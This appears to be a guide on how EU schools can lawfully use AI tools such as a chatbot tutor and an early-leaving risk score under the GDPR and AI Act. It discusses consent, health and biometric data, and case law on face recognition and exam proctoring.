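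The vital interests basis is for emergencies. If a pupil tells the tutor about an overdose, this basis could justify sending the message to a doctor, but not scanning every pupil's messages all year.

### When a pupil's consent is valid

Under Article 4(11), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. "Freely given" is the hardest condition for a school to meet. According to recital 42, consent is not free if the person has no genuine choice or cannot refuse or withdraw without detriment. Under recital 43, consent is also unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance of power, especially if the controller is a public authority. A state school is usually a public authority and also grades its pupils. Sweden's supervisory authority rejected pupils' consent to face recognition at a school in Skellefteå because of this imbalance.

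A pupil's consent can be valid, though. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent give the example of a public school that wants to print pupils' photographs in a student magazine. Pupils have a genuine choice there, as long as they can refuse without losing any education or services.

The alternative has to be about as good as the AI tool. A pupil's choice to decline system A may be free if they get the same exercises on paper with help from a teacher, but not if they have to sit in the library while the rest of the class uses the system. A parent's consent doesn't remove the imbalance either, because parents may worry that refusing will single out their child.

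Consent also places practical demands on the school, which must be able to prove that consent was given, ask separately for each purpose, and make withdrawing as easy as agreeing. If 40 of the 1,000 pupils refuse, the system has to run without their data, and consent is the wrong basis if it can't.

One of the most common errors is to ask for consent to something compulsory. Families think they can refuse, and learn that they can't only when one of them tries. The school can't then switch to public task, because the EDPB's guidelines say that a controller may not replace consent with another basis when problems arise with the consent. The school should decide on the correct basis before asking families for anything. If that basis is public task, the school should tell families that use of the system is compulsory and that they have a right to object.

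### When Article 8 applies

Article 8 applies when a provider relies on consent and offers an "information society service" directly to a child. Such a service is normally provided for payment, at a distance, electronically and at the user's individual request, though free apps funded by advertising can also count. A typical case is a consent-based homework chatbot that a 12-year-old signs up for at home.

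If the school sets up system A for its pupils under public task, Article 8 doesn't apply, because nobody is relying on consent. The article applies only to consent, not to the other five lawful bases, though many people misread it as requiring a parent's permission for anything under-16s do online. Even when a child is old enough to consent under Article 8, the consent must still be free, specific and informed. Article 8 doesn't cover a photograph in a printed magazine, so national law on children's capacity determines who can consent to it.

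GDPRLocal's *Digital Age of Consent under the GDPR* notes that member states have set widely different ages within the permitted range of 13 to 16. The table shows the ages for eight countries, as listed by GDPRWise, a website on GDPR compliance.

| Age at which a child can consent without a parent | Countries |
|---|---|
| 13 | Belgium, Sweden |
| 14 | Italy, Spain |
| 15 | France |
| 16 | Germany, Ireland, Netherlands |

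If the example school offered an optional online service on the basis of consent, it would need parents' authorisation for pupils aged 11 and 12 in Sweden and for those aged 11 to 15 in Germany. The United Kingdom's separate law lets children consent for themselves from age 13, according to Eduverse's *Children's consent*. These ages can change, so a school should check the current national act. For example, Spain's government sent parliament a bill in 2025 to raise the country's age to 16.

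The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes a proposal to set a minimum age of 16 for social media, video sharing and AI companions, with an exception for children aged 13 to 16 whose parents consent. This rule would determine whether a child may use a service at all, regardless of the service's lawful basis for using the child's data.

### Checking parental consent and pupils' ages

Where Article 8 requires a parent's consent, the controller must make reasonable efforts, given the available technology, to verify that a person with parental responsibility gave or authorised it. Under the EDPB's 2020 guidelines, the effort required depends on the risk, so an email to the parent may be enough for a low-risk service, but a riskier one needs stronger proof.

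Schools already hold parents' contact details, so the example school could send the request through its parent portal. This is safer than letting a pupil type in an address that may be the pupil's own. The school has no obvious reason to collect copies of parents' identity cards. Once pupils reach the national age, they can confirm or withdraw the consent themselves.

The EDPB's *Statement 1/2025 on Age Assurance* (2025) sets out ten principles for the separate problem of checking a child's age. "Age assurance" covers self-declaration, age estimation (for example from a face) and age verification (for example with an identity document).

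Under the statement, a service must show that an age check is necessary and proportionate to the risks for children, and must choose the least intrusive method that works. A service that checks everyone's age before showing content suitable for all ages would fail this test. A check should also not give the provider a new way to identify, locate, profile or track people. The provider will often have to carry out an impact assessment first.

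A service often only needs to know whether a user is above a certain age. The statement suggests that a third party could check the age and give the user a token, so the service sees only "over" or "under", not the date of birth. It also favours keeping no record of the data used for the check. People who can't or don't want to use one method should have another, and there should be a way to correct mistakes.

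The EDPB gives little support to self-declaration, where users simply state their age. It notes that the method's reliability depends mostly on the user's goodwill, and recalls the "serious doubts" it expressed in an earlier case about TikTok over using the method for high-risk processing. But it does not rule the method out for every service.

These principles are mainly for services that don't know who their users are, whereas a school knows every pupil's age. If the supplier of system A wants pupils to scan their faces, the school should refuse. It should instead give the supplier an age band for each account, but only if the tutor needs one. The tutor could, for instance, use age bands to keep mature reading material away from the youngest pupils.

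### Legitimate interests, and where private schools differ

Legitimate interests require the controller to pass a three-step test:

1. Interest: the controller or a third party has a real and lawful interest.
2. Necessity: the controller cannot reasonably achieve the aim by means that intrude less on people's rights.
3. Balance: the person's interests, rights and freedoms do not override that interest.

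The outcome of the legitimate interests balancing test depends on what the data are, what people could reasonably expect and how the use may affect them. A child's interests carry extra weight, which doesn't rule out this basis for pupils' data but means a school needs stronger reasons and safeguards than it would for adults' data.

Under Recital 47, public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, because it is for the legislator to give them a legal basis. A state school that finds its education act too vague to cover system B therefore cannot use a balancing test instead. Legitimate interests may still be available for activities outside the school's tasks, such as renting out its sports hall at weekends.

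Private schools have a wider choice of lawful basis. National law can give them a public task, for instance where they provide compulsory education, and they must then meet the same requirements of necessity and legal basis as a state school. Otherwise, they can assess whether they can rely on legitimate interests. The contract for school fees is of limited help because the parties are normally the school and the parents, not the pupil.

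A private school could probably pass the test for system A. Helping pupils with their schoolwork is a legitimate interest, and pupils would expect a tutor to keep their recent work. The school's case is weaker if it stores conversations for years or lets staff read them freely. System B is much harder to justify because it profiles every child, including the many who would never be close to leaving early. Pupils may also object under Article 21, and the school must then stop using their data unless it shows compelling grounds that override their interests.

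### The bases for systems A and B

The school should record a lawful basis for each use of pupils' data, because one product may need several. For lessons with system A, a state school could write "Article 6(1)(e), public task, under the section of the education act that requires us to teach". This basis covers the conversations a pupil needs to continue an exercise, but not the supplier's other uses of the logs. Using the logs to train AI needs a separate assessment, even when the proposed basis is legitimate interests. If the school wants to publish a story that a pupil wrote with the tutor, it can ask for consent, because the pupil can refuse without being disadvantaged.

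System B also reuses marks, absences and support records that staff collected for other purposes. Unless the school can rely on consent or a suitable law, Article 6(4) requires it to check whether the new purpose is compatible with the old ones. It must consider the link between the purposes, the context in which staff collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for pupils, and the safeguards. Using absences to find pupils who need help is close to the reason for recording them, but using a note about a pupil's family troubles to calculate a score is much further from the note's original purpose. If the records contain health data, the school also needs an exception under Article 9.

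The table gives the most defensible basis for each use. "Private school" means one to which national law gives no public task.

| Use | State school | Private school |
|---|---|---|
| A: tutor pupils and store their recent work | Public task, under the law on teaching | Legitimate interests, with short storage and limited staff access |
| A: publish a pupil's work on the school website as an optional extra | Consent | Consent |
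| B: score every pupil from marks and absences | Public task, if national law covers such predictions clearly enough | Legitimate interests, if the school can show that simpler methods fail |
| B: add support records to the score | Public task, only with a specific legal provision | Legitimate interests very unlikely to be enough |

If national law has no provision that clearly covers system B, a state school should not run it on individual pupils. Asking for consent wouldn't solve the problem, because the school would have to leave out of the scoring any child whose family refused, and those children may include some who most need help. The school could ask the education authority or the ministry for a clear legal rule and, in the meantime, have form tutors follow up absences as they do now.

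## Recognising health data and other special categories, including what an AI infers

To use a support-record note that mentions a pupil's epilepsy, the example school needs both a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and one of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2), because Article 9(1) prohibits the use of special-category data. The Court of Justice confirmed that both are required in December 2023, in a case about a German medical service that had assessed one of its own employees (C-667/21). The EDPB repeated this in draft guidelines on web scraping in July 2026.

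The exceptions cover:

- (a) explicit consent;
- (b) rights and duties under employment, social security and social protection law;
- (c) vital interests, if the person is physically or legally unable to consent;
- (d) the internal work of non-profit bodies with a political, philosophical, religious or trade union aim;
- (e) data that the person has manifestly made public;
- (f) legal claims and the work of courts;
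- (g) substantial public interest, on the basis of EU or national law;
- (h) health and social care;
- (i) public health;
- (j) archiving in the public interest, research and statistics.

This list omits legitimate interests and the ordinary public task, although schools rely on them for most of what they do. The Court also interprets the exceptions strictly (*Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, C-252/21, 2023).

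### What counts as health data

Article 4(15) defines health data as personal data related to a person's physical or mental health, including the provision of health care, that reveal information about their health status. Recital 35 extends this to past and future health and mentions disability and disease risk. It covers information regardless of source, so a teacher's observation can be health data just as a doctor's letter is.

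Information can be health data without including a diagnosis. In *Lindqvist* (2003), decided under the GDPR's predecessor, a Swedish parish volunteer had written on a website that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. The Court held that this was health data.

Article 9 does not list special educational needs as a separate category. A special-needs plan contains health data if it reveals a disability or disorder, as most such plans do. A plan for a gifted pupil or a newcomer learning the language of the school may reveal nothing about health, though the newcomer's plan may reveal ethnic origin.

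### How the Court of Justice brought inferences in

An AI system can infer sensitive information from data that look harmless. Three rulings between 2022 and 2024 brought much of this inferred information under Article 9.

In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), usually known as *OT*, a Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. Readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name, even though the name itself is not special-category data.

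Article 9 prohibits the use of data "revealing" ethnic origin or political opinions and data "concerning" health or sex life. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had observed that "concerning" seems to require a more direct link between the data and the category. The Court declined to treat the categories differently, partly because the GDPR's definition of health data uses the word "reveal". It held that publishing data liable to indirectly disclose a person's sexual orientation amounts to processing special-category data. Because the declarations were publicly available online, *OT* did not settle whether the same rule applies to a controller that keeps the data to itself.

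The Court went further on that point in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*. Meta collected data about Facebook users' visits to other websites and apps and linked them to the users' accounts. The Court held that Article 9 applies if such data can reveal information in a protected category about the user or someone else. A visit to a website may be enough, even if the user types nothing there. The national court has to check whether the data "actually allow" the information to be revealed.

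The Court added that it makes no difference whether the information is correct, or whether the controller is trying to obtain it. It also ruled that if a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, the prohibition covers the whole set as soon as it contains one sensitive item and no exception applies. If the example school exports complete pupil files to system B (the early-leaving score), one mention of a pupil's asthma could bring the entire export under Article 9. Exporting marks separately would avoid this.

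*Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024) concerned a German pharmacy that sold medicines on Amazon. A competitor sued because the pharmacy did not ask customers to consent to the use of their health data. The medicines were available only from pharmacies but needed no prescription, so a customer might have been buying them for a relative. The Advocate General thought that orders like these were not health data if they allowed "only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions" (quoted in Fratini, 2024).

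The Court disagreed. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), the customer's name, the delivery address and the details of the medicine together are health data, because they link a person to a product and its uses. The medicine need only be for the customer "with a certain degree of probability", and the data are still health data if the medicine is for someone else. The seller therefore needs the customer's explicit consent.

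### Intent, wrong inferences and reliability

After *Meta*, a controller can't avoid Article 9 by saying it never meant to infer anything. It's less clear how far this applies when nobody draws the inference. A class photograph may show who wears a headscarf or uses a wheelchair. Requiring an Article 9 exception for every class photograph would be odd, but the ruling doesn't clearly exclude it.

A wrong inference can still be special-category data. *Russmedia* (C-492/23, 2025) concerned an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The Court held that the claim about her sex life was special-category data whether or not it was true, as EU Law Analysis (2025) explains. By the same reasoning, a system that wrongly labels a pupil as dyslexic has produced health data about that pupil.

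The main open question is how reliable an inference has to be. Fiorentini (2024), in *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law*, finds a "capability test" in *OT*, under which data are sensitive if someone could deduce sensitive information from them. On this reading, *Lindenapotheke* adds a "probability test" based on how likely the deduction is. But the Court's remark about probability concerned a narrower point, the chance that the customer would be the one taking the medicine. The Court said little about how strongly the evidence must point to an illness, and it has never named a percentage.

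In July 2026 the Court of Justice again considered what counts as health data, in a case about Austria's online publication of doping bans (C-474/24). It held that doping data are not necessarily health data, according to MLex's *Publishing doping data complies with data rules if proportionate, EU court says* (2026). ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) explains that this depends on the context, and that naming the banned substance may indirectly reveal that an athlete has a particular condition. The ruling therefore puts some limit on the broad reading of health data, but it doesn't explain how that limit applies to a statistical model.

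Suppose a tool screens for dyslexia in the example school, where 70 of the 1,000 pupils have it. The tool flags 100 pupils, 50 of them correctly, so a flag raises the probability that a pupil is dyslexic from 7% to 50%. A court would be unlikely to call that too imprecise to count as health data, especially as the tool exists to detect the disorder. The 50 wrong flags are health data as well. Of the 900 pupils without a flag, 20 (about 2%) are dyslexic. The low scores of all 900 are arguably health data too, since recital 35 includes disease risk.

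### Does nearly everything become sensitive?

Critics worry that it does. Fiorentini gives the example of buying a book about a politician, which might suggest the buyer's political views even if the book is a present. The mixed-dataset rule makes the problem worse, because one such item can bring a whole database under the special-category rules. Controllers may then give up useful work because they can't be sure it is lawful.

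Fiorentini prefers the Advocate General's test, which depends on how certain the conclusion is, the context in which the controller uses the data, and the controller's expertise. Under this test, data held outside a medical setting by someone unable to interpret them might not be health data. In a school, this would exclude many amateur guesses about pupils' health, but these can do as much harm as expert ones. A teacher who reads "probable ADHD" on a dashboard may expect less of the pupil even if the software has no medical value. Fiorentini accepts that broad protection is crucial where people know much less than the controller or could suffer discrimination, and both are true of pupils.

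The broad reading also has limits. The EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, said in 2015 that data are not health data if nobody can reasonably draw conclusions about health from them, as with the number of steps walked. It warned that such raw data can quickly become health data once a dataset can be used to determine someone's health. A school should therefore consider what its whole dataset could reveal about someone's health, including when combined with anything the AI system can link to it. The critics are right that this creates work, and even running a canteen involves handling some special-category data. A school can still keep most of these data out of its AI systems.

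### From a diagnosis to a canteen order

The table applies the rulings to common school data, from the clearest case to the most doubtful.

| Data | Special-category data? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor's diagnosis | Yes | It states a fact about health |
| Special-needs plan | Almost always | Most plans name a disability or disorder, or support that points to one |
| Dyslexia-risk score | Very likely, even if wrong | The tool exists to estimate a disorder |
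| Distress disclosed to a chatbot | Often | "I have panic attacks" is health data; "I hate fractions" is not |
| Absence patterns | Sometimes | "Absent: illness" is health data, and regular absence on religious festivals may reveal religion; a few unexplained days usually reveal neither |
| Canteen choices | Usually not, for a single meal | A standing order for halal or kosher food probably reveals religion; a gluten-free one may reveal coeliac disease |

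The lower half of the table depends heavily on what other data the system can access. In England, where UK law applies, school management systems routinely combine attendance with ethnicity, health and safeguarding records, according to Privacy International's *From Playground to Database*. Some suppliers are now adding AI search and chatbots to these systems. Such a system may hold both a pupil's pattern of Tuesday absences and a record of their hospital appointments, and the software can connect the two.

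Privacy International also recalls that some English schools were told they could guess a pupil's ethnicity if the parents hadn't stated it. In an EU school, such a guess would be special-category data even if it was wrong, and it might also breach the accuracy principle.

### Which exceptions a school can use

Explicit consent under Article 9(2)(a) requires an express statement as well as the ordinary conditions for consent. It could suit an optional reading test, if families who decline still get help from a teacher. National law can rule out explicit consent for certain uses.

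For a state school, the main exception will usually be substantial public interest, under Article 9(2)(g). It requires a law that is proportionate, respects the essence of the right to data protection and provides suitable and specific safeguards. An act that obliges schools to assess pupils with disabilities and write support plans will often cover the plans, but not necessarily their use in a prediction model. In *OT*, the Court repeated that a law interfering with privacy must set clear and precise rules on its scope.

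The Lithuanian ethics commission argued that it needed to publish the declarations because it lacked the staff to check them all. The Court answered that a public authority's lack of resources can never justify interfering with fundamental rights. A court would probably reject the same argument from a school that wanted to score every pupil's mental health because it had only one counsellor.

The health care exception in Article 9(2)(h) allows data to be processed for purposes such as diagnosis and treatment, on the basis of law or a contract with a health professional. Under Article 9(3), the people who handle the data must be bound by professional secrecy or a similar duty, or work under the responsibility of a professional who is. A school psychologist could perhaps run a dyslexia screening tool on this basis, but a class teacher acting alone could not.

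Research under Article 9(2)(j) also needs a basis in EU or national law and the safeguards in Article 89, such as pseudonymisation. A university might study past support records to find out why pupils leave school early. However, once a form tutor acts on a particular pupil's score, the school is no longer doing research.

Member states can add their own conditions and limits under Article 9(4), but only for genetic, biometric and health data. Italy's data protection code lists school education as a matter of substantial public interest, but a law, regulation or general administrative act must still specify the types of data, the permitted operations and the safeguards. The code also subjects health data to protective measures set by the Italian supervisory authority. An exception that is valid in one country may therefore not be valid in another, and a supplier's assurance that its product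 is "GDPR compliant" does not show that it meets these national rules. If a solely automated decision uses special-category data, Article 22(4) further limits which exceptions are available.

### Using sensitive data to check an AI for bias

The AI Act separately permits the use of special-category data to find and correct bias. Suppose system B wrongly flags 12 of the school's 60 disabled pupils (20%) and 47 of the other 940 (5%). Unless the school links the scores to its disability records, it will see 59 wrong flags but not that the rate is four times as high for disabled pupils.

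Originally, Article 10(5) of the AI Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* deleted that paragraph and inserted Article 4a. The change has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Article 4a extends the permission to providers of other AI systems and to deployers, the organisations that use AI, which include schools. For the groups it adds, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a does not require them to look for bias.

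The use of special-category data must be strictly necessary. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* adds six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively;
- technical measures limit reuse and protect the data, including by pseudonymisation;
- only authorised people bound to confidentiality have access, under strict and documented controls;
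- no other party receives the data or gains access to them;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

The ban on access by other parties makes the permission hard for a school to use. The article doesn't say whether a processor counts as another party, so the safest course is to run the check on the school's own computers rather than send the supplier a list of disabled pupils. With only 60 disabled pupils, a smaller difference than the one above could easily be due to chance. Pooling data with other schools would give a more reliable result, but it would mean sharing the data.

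Recital 9 of the amending regulation describes bias detection as a substantial public interest, which links Article 4a to the exception in Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR. The school still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR for the bias check, because Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR's other rules in place (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 4a also does not let the school use disability as an input to the scores.

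In January 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor asked that any extension remain strictly necessary, clearly limited and well safeguarded, according to the National Law Review. The final text kept the strict necessity test, but the digital rights network EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendment weakens or complicates safeguards for special-category data. That concern is reasonable, because many more organisations may now use such data. But without Article 4a, a school would often have no lawful way to find out that a system treats disabled pupils worse.

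The Commission's separate Digital Omnibus would add an exception for AI to Article 9 itself. In July 2026 it still had to go through the legislative process, as Addleshaw Goddard (2026) noted.

### System A: health information that a pupil volunteers

If a pupil using the chatbot tutor for an essay types that they have stopped eating, the school processes health data by storing the message, even though it didn't ask for the information. The exception for data that someone has manifestly made public doesn't apply. Under *Meta*, it requires a clear choice to make the data accessible to an unlimited number of people, which a pupil typing into a tutor hasn't made.

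In *GC and Others* (C-136/17, 2019), a case about search engines that link to pages containing sensitive data, the Court applied the prohibition on processing such data to a search engine only within the framework of its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. In its draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB suggests that this reasoning may be relevant to incidental or residual collection of special-category data, if the controller takes measures to prevent it. The EDPB stresses that there is no general exemption and that each case needs its own assessment.

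A school could use the same argument for system A, but its position is weaker than a search engine's. It chose to give children an open chat box, and it can foresee that some will confide in it. The school therefore shouldn't keep a pupil's disclosure on purpose unless an exception covers it, such as a national law on pupil welfare that meets the conditions of Article 9(2)(g). For everything else, it should make disclosures less likely and remove them quickly. Before pupils start using the tutor, the school should:

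1. put a short notice by the chat box asking pupils to leave out health details and naming someone they can talk to;
2. have the tutor give that person's contact details when a pupil mentions serious distress, without adding a label to the pupil's account;
3. keep conversations only as long as pupils need them to continue an exercise;
4. forbid the supplier to reuse them.

A harder decision is whether the tutor should alert staff. A feature that scans every message for signs of distress deliberately processes health data, potentially about all 1,000 pupils, and needs its own exception. Without the feature, a call for help may go unread. The school should switch it on only if national child protection law supports it and trained staff will read the alerts promptly. Pupils would have a false sense of security if an alert sent on Friday evening went unread until Monday.

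If a teacher comes across such a message and the pupil is in immediate danger, the teacher should get help at once. Article 9(2)(c) allows the teacher to share health data in an emergency if the pupil can't consent, and child protection law may allow it in other cases. If the matter isn't urgent, the teacher can offer the pupil a talk with the counsellor and pass on only what national law allows. Once the school has made any record that the law requires, it should delete the message from the tutor's log. It shouldn't copy the message into the pupil's support record just in case, or let system B use it.

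Sometimes a pupil mentions a condition for a practical reason, such as needing larger type because of dyslexia. The AI tutor can offer larger type to everyone in its settings, so the school doesn't need to record why a pupil chose it.

With these measures, system A can go ahead under Article 9, though some legal risk remains until a court or authority rules on volunteered health data in a school chatbot.

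### System B: leave the support records out

The support records contain health data, and the example school has no exception that covers their use in a prediction about every pupil. Explicit consent would leave gaps in the scoring, the form tutors who read the scores are not health professionals, and a general education act is too vague for Article 9(2)(g). The school should therefore remove the support records from system B entirely, not just the diagnoses, because a note such as "extra time in exams, sees the psychologist on Thursdays" still points to a condition.

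The school should also remove the reasons for absence from its records and count only unexcused days, which leaves out most sick days and religious holidays. It should ask the supplier whether the model estimates health, ethnicity or religion as an intermediate step, or displays explanations such as "possible anxiety". Any such feature has to be turned off before the model produces its first score.

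A risk score based only on marks and unexcused absences is probably not special-category data, because pupils leave school early for many reasons. It still needs a clear basis in national law under Article 6. If the supplier replies that the model doesn't work well without the support records, the school should refuse system B unless national law specifically allows that use and provides safeguards.

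## Judging tools that watch pupils: face recognition, exam proctoring and emotion detection

Neither of the example school's systems uses a camera or a microphone, but the supplier of system A, the chatbot tutor, might release an update that adds spoken questions, a face login or alerts about unhappy pupils. Each would be subject to rules that don't apply to a log of typed answers.

### When a face or voice becomes biometric data

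A photograph of a pupil is personal data but not automatically biometric data. Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that make it possible to identify the person uniquely or confirm who they are. Article 9 covers biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. A teacher can therefore record a French oral exam and play it back for marking without processing biometric data, but Article 9 applies if software compares the recording with a stored voiceprint to confirm who is speaking.

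Face recognition software first finds the face in an image and usually rotates and scales it to a standard position and size. A neural network then turns the face into a template, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same person. To compare templates *a* and *b*, the software may calculate their cosine similarity, *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. It reports a match if the result is above a chosen threshold. With a higher threshold, the software accepts fewer strangers but rejects more genuine pupils.

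The error rate also depends on how many templates the software searches. Suppose it wrongly matches two people once in 10,000 comparisons. A stranger who claims to be a particular pupil has a 0.01% chance of getting in. At a gate that searches the templates of 1,000 pupils, the chance is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, if the comparisons are independent.

Article 9 applies to face recognition even if the software deletes the biometric templates right after comparing them. eCampus, an Italian online university, used face recognition in 2024 to check the attendance of trainee teachers. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 29 gennaio 2026* (2026), a decision of Italy's data protection authority, the trainees photographed their faces and identity documents before the course. When the instructor started a check during a lesson, the trainees took a new picture by webcam. In the later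 version of the system, the software made a template from each of the two pictures, compared the templates and deleted them. eCampus argued that the photographs it kept between checks weren't biometric data. Even if that is right, the comparison itself was biometric processing, and the authority found it unlawful.

### Attendance, school gates and canteens

A school that wants to use biometric data needs one of the Article 9 exceptions. It must also show that it couldn't achieve the same aim in a less intrusive way, and this second requirement decided most of the school cases.

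An upper-secondary school in Skellefteå, northern Sweden, tested face recognition on 22 pupils for three weeks. The system registered pupils as they entered the classroom, according to Privacy International's *Swedish school fined for facial recognition use*. The municipality wanted to save teachers' time, and estimated that they spent about 17,000 hours a year taking attendance. IAPP's *How to interpret Sweden's first GDPR fine on facial recognition in school* reports that the data stayed on an offline computer in a locked cabinet, that guardians gave explicit consent and that pupils could opt out.

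Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019) records that the authority fined the municipality SEK 200,000, or about €20,000, in August 2019. The authority rejected the consent because of the imbalance of power and found that the trial intruded on pupils more than checking attendance required. It also found that the municipality had neither assessed the risks adequately nor consulted the authority beforehand. The locked cabinet protected the data against theft but did not affect whether the school needed them.

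The French cases concerned a plan that never went into operation. In December 2018 the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur approved a trial of face recognition for consenting pupils at the gates of two upper-secondary schools, one in Nice and one in Marseille. In October 2019 the CNIL imposed no fine but advised that the plan was neither necessary nor proportionate, since staff could control entry with badges.

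On 27 February 2020, the Marseille administrative court annulled the council's decision. It held that head teachers, not the region, were responsible for controlling access, and that a signed form did not secure free consent from pupils under the school's authority. The region had also failed to show that badge checks, with ordinary video surveillance if need be, would not be enough.

Poland is the exception. A primary school in Gdańsk used fingerprints to check which children had paid for lunch. In 2019/20 it scanned 680 children with their parents' written consent. Four others identified themselves in another way and had to wait until the rest had gone in. In early 2020 the Polish authority fined the school PLN 20,000 (roughly €4,600) and ordered it to delete the fingerprint data, because it considered the scans unnecessary and the queuing rule unfair. That August the provincial administrative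 court in Warsaw annulled the decision, accepting that parents' explicit consent could justify the scans. People still cite the fine as proof that school fingerprinting is illegal, which is wrong unless they also mention the judgment. A Polish school should check whether a higher court has since ruled.

The Warsaw judgment gives consent more weight than the Swedish and French decisions do, but their reasoning seems stronger for anything pupils have to use. It is hard to call a choice free when refusing sends a seven-year-old to the back of the lunch queue every day, even though a card would have worked just as well.

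Recent Italian decisions follow the stricter line. In January 2026, the Garante fined the university eCampus €50,000 for using face recognition to check attendance at online training. eCampus had first used a pop-up that trainees clicked to confirm they were there, but switched because lessons had 400 to 500 participants and anyone could click a pop-up. It later went back to the pop-up. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor sanctions eCampus on facial recognition in online training* (2026) reports that the availability of less invasive tools counted against the university.

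eCampus relied on consent, although trainees who refused could not take the course. It pointed out that they could enrol with another provider, but the Garante answered that consent isn't free if it depends on what competitors happen to offer. Accreditation guidelines that required proof of attendance didn't help either, because they said nothing about biometrics. The university's impact assessment, which it produced only during the investigation, was an unsigned spreadsheet with no certain date.

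The rule also protects staff. EDPB's *Biometrics for attendance recording. The Italian SA fines a high school* describes a March 2025 decision against a school in Tropea that used biometrics to record staff attendance.

### Exam proctoring in Italy and the Netherlands

Proctoring software monitors students who take an exam remotely. A less intrusive option is harder to identify here, because no teacher is in the room. In *From data subjects to data suspects*, Giannopoulou, Ducato and colleagues (2023) distinguish live watching by a person, recording for later review, and automated systems that verify identity or flag suspicious behaviour. They found that European authorities and courts judged the tools differently depending on which features an institution had switched on.

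Bocconi, a private university in Milan, used software from the US company Respondus during the pandemic. Its LockDown Browser blocked other programs and web pages. Respondus Monitor filmed the student, recorded keystrokes and response times, and checked whether the face in front of the camera changed or disappeared. After the exam it flagged possible misconduct and ranked the recordings by how urgently the professor should review them, according to Portolano's *The Italian Data Protection Authority fines Italian university Bocconi for unlawful processing*.

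Bocconi argued that identification happened only when the professor looked at the initial photograph. But according to EDRi's *No biometric surveillance for Italian students during exams* (2021), Respondus had stated that its software made a biometric template to monitor whether the same person stayed at the screen. The Garante held that this was biometric processing even though the software didn't search a database of faces. It also classed the software's flags as profiling, whether or not a professor made the final decision.

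In September 2021 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined Bocconi University €200,000 and banned it from further using students' biometric data. No Italian law authorised biometric checks in exams, and the Garante rejected students' consent as a legal basis because their only alternative was to sit the exam in person during a pandemic. It also objected to vague privacy information, excessive data retention and poorly protected transfers to the United States.

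The case then went through the Italian courts. In Corte di Cassazione's *Ordinanza n. 12967 del 13/05/2024* (2024), Italy's highest civil court held that software processes biometric data if it analyses a person's features or behaviour, highlights anomalies and produces a video or photo that allows or confirms unique identification. This applies even if a human does the final check. The Garante Privacy decision on eCampus states that this ruling and a Milan judgment of November 2025 confirmed the Garante's findings. The fine may have fallen to €150,000 after the court proceedings, according to Constructor's *How to Run Exam Monitoring in Italy Without Getting Fined* (2026), a page from a company that sells proctoring software.

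Dutch courts reached the opposite result. Two student councils and a student sued the University of Amsterdam over its use of Proctorio, another proctoring program. They lost in interim proceedings in June 2020 (Erasmus Magazine, *Court sides with University of Amsterdam on use of surveillance software*) and again on appeal in June 2021. The courts accepted public task as the lawful basis and agreed that the university needed the software for some exams while Covid-19 rules kept students away.

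The main difference between the cases was that the University of Amsterdam did not use face recognition to identify students, so the Dutch courts did not treat its webcam images as biometric data. Article 9 therefore did not prohibit the proctoring, whereas Bocconi needed a specific law and had none. The universities also made different legal arguments, with Bocconi relying on consent and Amsterdam on its statutory task. The courts may have interpreted the law differently too. The Italian court's definition of biometric data is broad enough that it might have covered some programs that a Dutch court would consider ordinary video.

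The Dutch rulings did not give proctoring general approval. In an answer published by the lower house of the Dutch parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2021), the minister concluded from the appeal ruling that universities can arrange proctoring in line with the GDPR. An earlier answer had told universities to prefer suitable alternative forms of exam, but accepted that proctoring could be necessary to avoid delaying students. The Dutch data protection authority looked into online teaching in mid-2020 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Rapport definitieve bevindingen*). It did not rule out proctoring, but its recommendations included revisiting the impact assessment when Covid-19 measures eased and involving the data protection officer before any decision.

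Legal scholars also disagreed. Eskens (2020), in *De wettelijke mogelijkheden voor online proctoring door universiteiten zijn zeer beperkt*, found the first ruling understandable but argued that the law leaves universities very little room for proctoring. *Nieuwe manier van tentamensurveillance* (2020), in the same issue, defended proctoring as a potentially lawful alternative. A 2021 survey by Giannopoulou and colleagues gives Eskens some support on necessity. Many of the staff surveyed, at universities in the UK, Italy and the Netherlands, had run online exams without remote invigilation. The survey's 194 responses can't be generalised, but they suggest that other kinds of exam were possible.

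Accuracy is a separate concern. A Black student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam complained that Proctorio had trouble detecting her face. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, found enough evidence to presume discrimination. In October 2023 it concluded that the university had rebutted the presumption in her case. A school that bought proctoring software would need its own evidence that the software works equally well for all its pupils.

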